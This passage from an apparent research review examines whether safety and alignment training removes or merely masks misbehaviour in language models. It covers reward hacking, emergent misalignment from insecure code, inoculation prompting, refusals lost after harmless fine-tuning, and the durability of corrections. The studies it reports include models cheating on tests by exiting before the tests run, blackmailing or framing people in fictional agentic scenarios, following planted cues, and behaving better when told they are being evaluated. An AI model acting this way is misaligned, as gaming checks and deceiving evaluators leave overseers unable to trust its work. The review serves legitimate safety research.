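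A gap in the training prompts could explain this pattern. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gap in the training of Anthropic's own models. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in fictional agentic tests, and nearly all of their training environments for harmlessness were conversations without tools. When the researchers later added tool definitions and more varied instructions to some of these conversations, misbehaviour on the agentic tests fell faster during training, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

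Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the Anthropic experiment with four open models. The models learned to reward hack under most settings, but wider misalignment was inconsistent. In one run, a 7-billion-parameter model framed an innocent colleague in 65 per cent of trials, yet scored between 2.5 and 5.5 per cent on three other tests of misalignment. So reward hacking doesn't always lead to wider misalignment, and a single test can be misleading about whether it has.

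The researchers also found that one misaligned model misbehaved less when they added a note to the prompt that an evaluation was under way. The note reduced misbehaviour more than an instruction to behave well did. They aren't confident in this effect, because they tried it on only two models with small samples. If it is real, some clean results in tests of suppression may occur because the model recognises that it is being tested.

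### Inoculation prompting

The most reliable remedy the Anthropic team tried was inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that makes the unwanted behaviour acceptable. Jose and Stastny, for instance, told their model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The model still learns to hack, but as something its instructions permit. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the method reduced the wider misalignment in the Anthropic study by 75 to 90 per cent, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

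*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) offers an explanation based on supervised fine-tuning. An instruction requesting the unwanted output makes that output more likely before training starts, so training has less reason to change the model's general tendencies. For example, an output with a probability of one in 1,000 has a next-token loss of 6.9, but if the instruction raises that probability to one in two, the loss is only 0.69. The paper also warns that the model may learn to show the behaviour whenever a contextual trigger is present.

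Jose and Stastny tested inoculation prompting with reinforcement learning on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so a model could pass only by cheating. Their prompt described two ways to cheat, which were exiting the program before the tests ran and storing the expected answers. Models that learned to cheat without the inoculation prompt became more misaligned on a range of other tests. Models trained with the prompt also cheated, but they scored about the same on those other tests as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit in a smaller model, whose worst results on two tests came from runs with inoculation prompts.

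Dubiński and colleagues looked for prompts that still trigger a suppressed behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without the instruction, the model was much less misaligned than one fine-tuned without it. But it often gave misaligned answers under other instructions, including harmless ones such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original GPT-4.1 did not, and neither did a version trained on secure code.

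Reinforcement learning may leave weaker triggers than this, because the model learns from its own answers and often from its own reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues imitated both conditions in supervised experiments on models that had learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions. Repeating the training instruction produced misaligned answers 21.6 per cent of the time when GPT-4.1 had learned from another model's answers, and 11.6 per cent when it had learned from its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate fell from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent when the training examples included reasoning. They did not test reinforcement learning itself.

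Inoculation prompting limits how far the effects of reward hacking spread, but the model still writes programs that exit before their tests run. Developers who want working code have to repair the tests or penalise the cheat.

### Evidence from inside models

If RLHF only hides a behaviour, a small change at the end of the network should be able to produce the same effect. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on text and mathematics, using the base model LLaMA2 and LLaMA2-chat, the version its developers had aligned. A language model processes its input through many layers, and a final layer converts the result into a score for each possible next token. The researchers froze everything in the base model except this final layer, which they trained to match the chat model's predictions. The altered model therefore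 processed its input exactly as the base model did and differed only in how it scored the next token.

| Test, with 7 billion parameters | Base model | New final layer only | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic answers | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful answers to unsafe requests | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Correct answers to mathematics problems | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |

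The new final layer alone eliminated the unsafe and toxic answers on these tests, even though the base model's earlier layers were unchanged and kept everything they had learned from harmful text. The base and chat models differed most in the first ten or so tokens of an answer, which determine whether the model refuses or complies, and the final layer reproduced these differences almost perfectly.

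This shows that a model can stop giving harmful answers while keeping the internal mechanisms that produced them. It doesn't show that the chat model works this way, because its developers changed all its layers and some of those changes may have altered those mechanisms. The comparison also reflects everything done to get from one model to the other, so it can't isolate the effect of preference training.

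The evidence here includes no comparable experiment on code, but the mathematics results suggest how code might differ. The final layer provided only about half of the improvement in mathematics. In one problem, the altered model set out its working like the chat model but added three numbers incorrectly. A refusal to write ransomware depends mostly on how the answer begins, so a shallow change could be enough to produce it, whereas writing a correct program is more like getting the sum right. If this comparison holds, training is more likely to hide harmful code that a model refuses to write than bugs it has learned to avoid through better reasoning. The comparison is uncertain, though, because *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* found no deeper change even in mathematics.

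Internal evidence can also fail to reveal a hidden fault. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, the internal activity for the planted fault resembled the activity for writing secure code, so a monitor that looked for unusual patterns might miss it. Dubiński and colleagues cite a study of models with a trigger that made them switch languages. The trigger worked largely through the parts of the network that normally control the output language, so there may be no separate component to find and delete.

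### How far alignment training carries over

If training changes a model's general tendencies, its effects should reach situations unlike the training examples. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with fictional dilemmas in which Claude could reach a goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22 per cent of trials. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant resisted temptation lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When the training answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1 per cent.

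However, training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the score much more than the model's general conduct, since misbehaviour in separate automated audits did not fall. After that training, a developer could no longer have relied on the test to detect misbehaviour.

A different set of examples, in which Claude advised users facing ethical dilemmas, did better. These conversations looked quite unlike the test because Claude had no tools and no temptation of its own. With 3 million tokens of these examples, the model did as well on the dilemmas as with 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and it did best in the audits. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate of unethical choices was 19 per cent.

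The effects of training on documents can also carry over to a model's behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues cut a model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent by training it on texts about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models could learn different values from identical fine-tuning if they had first been trained on different documents about how they should behave.

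Other experiments with documents had less success. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 fictional accounts of AIs making good choices, using a dataset from *Alignment Pretraining*. The model gave better answers to questions close to those in the documents. After reasoning training, however, it did no better on agentic tests than a model trained on accounts of AIs behaving badly, or one trained on neither kind of account. The tests included impossible coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. OpenAI's documents were narrower than Anthropic's, and the later training covered mathematics, code and reasoning but not safety, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

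Jose and Stastny trained Llama on 56,000 texts that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses, hoping for the same effect as an inoculation prompt. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, even when challenged, but once it had learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the texts. A model's stated views are therefore a poor guide to how further training will change it. Jose and Stastny suggest that such texts can create a new association, as theirs did between reward hacking and a style of moral reasoning, but do not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

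The broadest improvement came from rewarding good conduct directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) took an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning run and added a small amount of data that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The new model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of reward hacking, than a model given the same amount of training without this data. Rewarding good conduct only in conversations about health also reduced reward hacking and deception elsewhere. The new model was also more resistant to prompts designed to make it misbehave, which is better evidence that bad behaviour isn't merely hidden than a high score on ordinary prompts.

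None of these experiments measured whether a model stopped writing bugs or vulnerabilities, so they are only indirectly relevant to most unwanted code. A model that behaves better in general might check its work more honestly, but it would still need to know that a 1,024-bit key is too short. Kutasov and colleagues also do not claim that their methods would prevent a model from learning to hack in environments that encourage it, so developers would still have to correct the rewards.

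## Does suppression last when the model is trained again?

Developers usually keep training a model after correcting a fault. A company may download an open model and fine-tune it on its own code, and a laboratory often builds its next version on the last one. This later training may have nothing to do with the fault, but it changes the parameters that hold the correction. The fault can therefore return without anyone intending it, even in a model that passed every test on release.

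### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

The clearest evidence comes from refusals of harmful requests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models on ordinary, harmless instructions and answers. Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with about 6 per cent of the harmful requests in a standard test. After 100 examples, it complied with about 75 per cent. Two versions with extra safety training rose from zero to 60 and 86 per cent. The other model, Qwen, showed the same pattern.

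This training also lowered the Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 69 to 55 per cent. LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, did much less damage. Compliance stayed at 2 per cent after 100 examples but reached 45 per cent after 5,000.

The refusals were also easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought compliance back to zero after the smaller amount of harmless training, and 50 were enough after the larger. Guo and colleagues also found that, inside the Llama model, a signal favouring refusal still grew from layer to layer, but one favouring compliance grew faster. In a similar repair, Chen and colleagues attached their separately trained final layer to a model that had lost its safety training and recovered 88 per cent of the effect.

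Training with no harmful content brought the harmful answers back, so safety training had masked them. The harmless training seems to have masked the refusals in turn. This second conclusion is less certain, because the study did not include a model that had never learned to refuse, and such a model might also learn quickly from ten examples. The extra safety training used SFT or a preference method, so the results may not hold for RLHF with PPO.

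The type of later training may matter too. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that RLVR preserves refusals that SFT would erode. Starting from the KL-penalised optimum, they show that the share of safe answers to a prompt changes by no more than

|Cov(s, w)| / E[w], where w = exp(g/β)

Here s is the chance that a kind of answer is safe, g is the chance that it earns the reward, and the covariance and average are taken over the starting policy. If safety is unrelated to reward, the covariance is zero and the share of safe answers stays the same. In the earlier example with five kinds of program, safety and reward were related because every insecure program passed the tests while some others failed. The formula gives a change of 11.4 percentage points, exactly the rise in the insecure share.

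However, the formula treats each prompt separately, so it can't be used to predict how training on mathematics problems affects a model's answers to harmful requests through shared parameters. Harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals in this way. The argument therefore depends on experiments. Cho and colleagues report that models trained with RLVR on mathematics or code kept or improved their refusals on five safety tests. The fine-tuned models in the comparison had learned from different data, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

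### From insecure code to harmful advice

Emergent misalignment is harder to correct because it appears in answers to many kinds of questions. Researchers usually produce it by fine-tuning a model on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with a program that contains a subtle vulnerability and no warning about it.

Dubiński and colleagues repeated two comparisons that help explain why the harm spreads beyond code. Models trained to answer the same requests with secure code behaved normally. Models trained on the insecure programs, but with users requesting them for a legitimate purpose such as teaching a security course, also behaved normally, at least on plain questions. The vulnerable code is the same whether or not users asked for it, so the difference must come from what the code implies about the assistant. An assistant that inserts a vulnerability unasked is probably malicious, and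 the model seems to learn that character along with the code.

Training with legitimate requests still caused some misalignment. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when the researchers presented the questions as material for a class.

*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025) offers a more mechanical explanation. LoRA leaves little room for new information, so a model may learn to produce insecure code more easily through a single change towards general malice than through many specific changes. Cundy varied the amount of room by trying ranks from 2 to 512, and found the most misalignment at a rank of about 50. The drop at higher ranks fits the explanation, since a model with more room could learn insecure coding as a separate skill. The explanation doesn't account for the drop at lower ranks, where there was perhaps too little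 room to learn either malice or insecure coding.

### Correcting a broadly misaligned model

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, tested how well developers can correct such a model and how long the correction lasts. They used LoRA at rank 32 to train GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, on the 6,000 insecure programs, then asked it eight open-ended questions 100 times each. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values, and answers below 30 counted as misaligned. The training raised the misaligned share from about 1.5 to 29.5 per cent. For example, when a user mentioned feeling bored, the model suggested taking expired medicines.

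No particular cue triggered this behaviour, so the researchers could not write examples aimed at it. Instead, they used 500 general questions on subjects such as tax fraud and relationships, with safe and helpful answers written by Claude Opus 4.6. SFT trained the model to imitate those answers. In GRPO, the model wrote eight answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini's scores were the reward. PEARL, the researchers' new method, is a version of GRPO that also trains the model to recover from bad beginnings. In the main comparison, GRPO and PEARL both followed a short round of SFT.

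To test whether the corrections would last, the researchers trained each corrected model on the insecure programs again. They made three passes through the set (18,000 examples in total), the same amount of training that had caused the misalignment. They gave the same training to the original GPT-OSS-20B, which had never been misaligned.

| Share of misaligned answers | After correction | After 2,000 insecure examples | After 6,000 | After 18,000 |
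|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.83% | 7.21% | 10.48% | 14.82% |
| GRPO | 3.15% | 4.30% | 5.52% | 6.28% |
| PEARL | 1.02% | 1.15% | 1.42% | 1.67% |
| Original model, no correction needed | 1.45% | 13.31% | 19.11% | 26.52% |

Immediately after the correction, the difference between the SFT and GRPO models was too small to distinguish from the variation between three runs. After training on 18,000 more insecure examples, the SFT model gave more than twice as many misaligned answers as the GRPO model. A developer who tested the models only before release would have had no reason to expect this difference.

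The original model serves as a baseline for how fast a model learns the fault for the first time. All three corrected models learned it more slowly, though we would expect them to learn it faster if the fault were still present but easy to bring back. However, they had also received safety training that the original model had not, which may have made them harder to corrupt whether or not the old fault remained. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to give the original model the same safety training before exposing it to the insecure code.

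PEARL's advantage over GRPO is also much smaller than the main comparison suggests. Without SFT beforehand, GRPO left only 0.25 per cent of answers misaligned, rising to 3.22 per cent after training on 18,000 insecure examples. PEARL also samples three times as many answers per question as ordinary GRPO. When GRPO sampled the same number, it ended at 1.50 per cent, compared with 0.12 per cent for PEARL without SFT.

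The evidence suggests that PEARL did not just learn to score well with GPT-4o-mini, which both set the reward and graded the results. PEARL's final rate was 0.5 per cent or lower under each of three other judges. On 48 new questions, graded by GPT-4o-mini, PEARL ended at 2.0 per cent, GRPO at 5.9 and SFT at 10.4.

Harmless training did not revive the misalignment. After training on 6,000 worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems, every corrected model gave misaligned answers less than 1 per cent of the time. A plausible reason that refusals were lost but misalignment did not return is that ordinary training data pulls a model towards helpfulness. This would lead it to comply with harmful requests that safety training was meant to make it refuse, but not to give harmful replies to a bored user.

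### Practising recovery from bad beginnings

PEARL stands for prefix-expanded adversarial reinforcement learning. Before training, the misaligned model wrote 50 answers to each of the 500 questions, and the researchers kept those that GPT-4o-mini scored below 30. They found at least one such answer for 96 per cent of the questions.

During training, the current model answers each question from three starting points. One is the question alone, as in ordinary GRPO. For the other two, the software takes a stored bad answer, cuts it off at a random point within the first 40 tokens, and has the model continue from there. The model writes eight continuations from each starting point. GPT-4o-mini scores only the new text, so a continuation that turns back towards safe advice earns a high reward despite its bad opening.

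GRPO then compares the eight continuations from each starting point with one another and updates the model only on the new text. If it pooled all 24, the continuations from the plain question would usually score highest just because they had an easier start.

Safety training tends to change the later parts of an answer least. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared a safety-trained Llama model with its base model and found that their predictions differed most in the first few tokens and much less later. They attribute this to a training signal that weakens as the answer goes on. When they supplied the first four tokens of a harmful answer, a safety-trained Llama model continued it 47.5 per cent of the time.

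Ordinary GRPO does little to fix this weakness. Once a model starts nearly all its answers well, its samples contain hardly any bad beginnings, so training rarely teaches it to recover from them. Suppose later training makes the model begin badly in 20 per cent of its answers. If it recovers from only one bad beginning in ten, 18 per cent of its answers will be harmful, compared with 2 per cent if it recovers from nine in ten. On this account, PEARL does not need to erase the tendency to begin badly, because it teaches the model to recover before it gives a harmful answer.

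Showing the model bad beginnings is not enough to make suppression last. The researchers also tried a supervised version, in which the model learned to follow each bad beginning with a fixed sentence of regret and a prepared safe answer. Misalignment fell to 1.56 per cent at first, almost as low as with PEARL, but rose to 12.54 per cent after training on the 18,000 insecure examples. PEARL's suppression seems to have lasted better because the model practised its own recoveries and was rewarded for them.

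The same idea could apply to programs. A base code model continues careless code with more careless code, and rewarding it for finishing such files well would train it to write careful code instead. He et al. did not test this.

### A fault with a known trigger

In a second experiment, the researchers trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions. Most of the training questions included a cue that pointed to a wrong option, such as a note from a supposed expert or a line of code that looked like part of the grader. The model learned to notice the cue partway through its reasoning and choose that option. The researchers measured how often the cue made the model switch to the wrong option on questions it answered correctly without the cue. For GPT-OSS-20B, this rate rose from 26.1 to 70.3 per cent.

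The researchers knew the trigger, so their correction could target it directly. They used 1,000 more questions with misleading cues, this time paired with sound reasoning and the right answers.

| Cheating rate, GPT-OSS-20B | After correction | After 2,000 more cheating examples | After 6,000 harmless examples instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
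| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

PEARL again lasted longest, but none of the corrections was very durable. Even training on the harmless mathematics and programming examples roughly doubled the cheating rate, though it had not doubled the rate of broader misalignment.

The result was different for Qwen3-4B, a smaller model. After training on 500 more cheating examples, the SFT and PEARL models both cheated about 7.5 per cent of the time, but after 2,000 the SFT model cheated much less than the PEARL model. He et al. think SFT did well because its examples dealt directly with the cue. PEARL's advantage is therefore greatest when developers cannot identify what triggers a fault.

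A model could also learn to give the right letter while its reasoning still led to the wrong one. The researchers checked for this on 30 questions by having GPT-4o-mini read only the reasoning. Before correction, 33 per cent of the model's correct answers followed reasoning that pointed to the planted option. Every correction reduced this to 7 per cent or less, so the reasoning changed as well as the final letter.

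### When reinforcement learning changes nothing

An earlier technical report from the same group found reinforcement learning much less effective. The researchers planted similar forms of cheating in three models of 3 to 20 billion parameters, then tried to remove them. SFT reduced the cheating by 83 per cent on average and worked in every case. GRPO and PPO reduced it by only 13 per cent on average, with some large successes and many complete failures. In one model, two GRPO runs removed most of the cheating, but a third that differed only in its random seed removed none.

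The researchers also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. DPO had almost no effect in eight of nine combinations of model and fault. Its loss falls as the better answer in a pair becomes more probable relative to the worse one, and this can happen without changing the answer the model gives.

GRPO and PPO probably failed because the planted cheating was too consistent. These models cheated on 98.5 to 100 per cent of questions. When every answer in a group earns the same low reward, GRPO has no better answer to reinforce. PPO soon learns to predict that low reward, so no answer scores higher than predicted. The training logs support this explanation, since the failed runs contained no group with a usable difference in reward. The researchers also sampled eight answers to each of 30 questions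 from the Qwen model, and it cheated every time, even with the randomness set very high. SFT avoids the problem because its examples supply the right answer, so the model doesn't have to produce it first.

With extra randomness and eight samples per question, GRPO eliminated one kind of cheating completely, but with 16 samples it had no effect. This is unexpected because more samples should make a correct answer more likely to appear. One possibility, proposed in the technical report, is that the extra samples diluted the training signal, but results vary so much between runs that chance is at least as good an explanation.

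The later study supports the main account. Its misaligned model gave acceptable answers about 70 per cent of the time, so GRPO had good answers to reinforce. The cheating models were less consistent than before because a fifth of their training questions had no cue. GRPO succeeded on GPT-OSS-20B.

On Qwen3-4B, however, GRPO without SFT left the cheating rate at 74.8 per cent. He and colleagues again attribute this to a lack of variation between samples, but that can't be the whole reason. The run had no KL penalty, so the model would not have changed without differences in reward. Its accuracy on questions without cues fell from 46.8 to 25.1 per cent, so some updates did take place and made it worse. Adding a short round of SFT before GRPO brought cheating down to 1.3 per cent.

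A coding fault that appears in every sample would probably need the same preparation.

### Does a return to the original rate show erasure?

The technical report makes a stronger claim for SFT, concluding that it erased the planted cheating. After correction, the small models followed the three kinds of cue in 26 to 34 per cent of cases, compared with 33 to 44 per cent for models that had never learned to cheat. The report treats these rates as statistically indistinguishable.

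The figures can't support that conclusion. One of the corrected rates was 29.4 per cent with a standard deviation of 13.5 points between runs, so a sizeable difference could easily have gone unnoticed. SFT also doesn't always return a model to its original rate. GPT-OSS-20B followed one kind of cue 91.5 per cent of the time before anyone planted a habit in it, and SFT brought this down to 9.5 per cent, so SFT must have taught that model a new habit of ignoring cues. It may have done the same in the small models, leaving the planted habit in place and ending near their original rates by coincidence.

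Models that behave alike can also respond differently to further training. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes Llama models that went through the same stages of fine-tuning in different orders. The models' predictions on the relevant prompts were nearly identical, but they diverged when the researchers trained the models to forget some of the material.

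A better test is to teach the fault again and see whether the corrected model learns it faster than a model that never had it. *Lost but not erased* (2026) applies this test to speech models that first learned German and then heard only French. These models relearned German to a set level of accuracy in 14.3 per cent fewer steps than models that had never heard it. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the earliest layers, so a trace of German had survived in those layers.

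The test doesn't always find such a trace. *UNO* (2025) compares image models trained to forget something with models retrained without it. With pictures of faces, the forgotten feature returned more readily in every model that had once learned it, but with handwritten digits it returned less readily. The models' behavior just after forgetting did not predict which would happen.

The technical report trained its corrected models further, but only on harmless data. After more SFT, the average cheating rate on new questions fell from 47 to 33 per cent, so further training does not always undo the correction. The later study instead trained models to cheat again, and cheating in the SFT version of GPT-OSS-20B rose from 5.9 to 35.5 per cent.

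The choice of harmless data can also change the result. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), forgotten material returns most readily when the new text has a similar sentence structure. In one experiment, about 24 training steps on such text restored almost all of the forgotten material, while text that resembled the test questions had much less effect. If this holds for code, retraining on old-fashioned but harmless programs would test a security correction harder than retraining on mathematics problems.

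### Durability in the code itself

The experiments on emergent misalignment start with insecure code but measure answers to questions. He and colleagues did not check whether their corrected models still wrote vulnerable programs. Their grading would not have shown this either, because GPT-4o-mini gave a neutral score of 50 to any answer that was only unrelated code. The 500 correction examples were questions about life and law, so they provided little training signal for changing how the model wrote code. A model could score almost perfectly on this test and still put a vulnerability in most of its code.

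Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, did measure code after further training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on internet comments, which contained no programs, and then had the models solve the HumanEval problems. They checked the solutions with two static analysers, Bandit and Pylint. Training on polite comments increased the rate of flagged issues by 16 per cent relative to the starting model, and training on toxic comments increased it by 34 per cent. The programs passed their tests at least as often as before. Longer training strengthened the effect, and the Qwen model, which specialises in code, changed less than the Llama model.

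This is the closest evidence that unrelated training can make a model's code less secure while its test results stay the same. But HumanEval problems are short exercises with few openings for an attack, and Pylint mostly looks for general programming errors. The researchers filtered out several kinds of warnings unrelated to security, but the increase in warnings may still reflect careless code more than exploitable code. They also did not start from a model that had just received a security correction, so the result shows a general decline rather than the loss of a specific correction.

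Researchers have mostly tested security corrections on new tasks, without training the model again. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) reports that the benefits of fine-tuning on secure code often carried over to unfamiliar programs, though unevenly. The test covered only three new scenarios.

Security training can undo earlier gains. *SecPI* (2026) reports the effects of fine-tuning two 32-billion-parameter models on examples of reasoning about security. QwQ, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, then solved fewer of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, while a Qwen model that had learned by imitating a stronger model solved more. This held for examples from three different teacher models. With only one model of each kind, the cause could be something other than reinforcement learning. Even so, a developer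 who fine-tunes a model for security after RLVR should test again for the bugs that RLVR had reduced.
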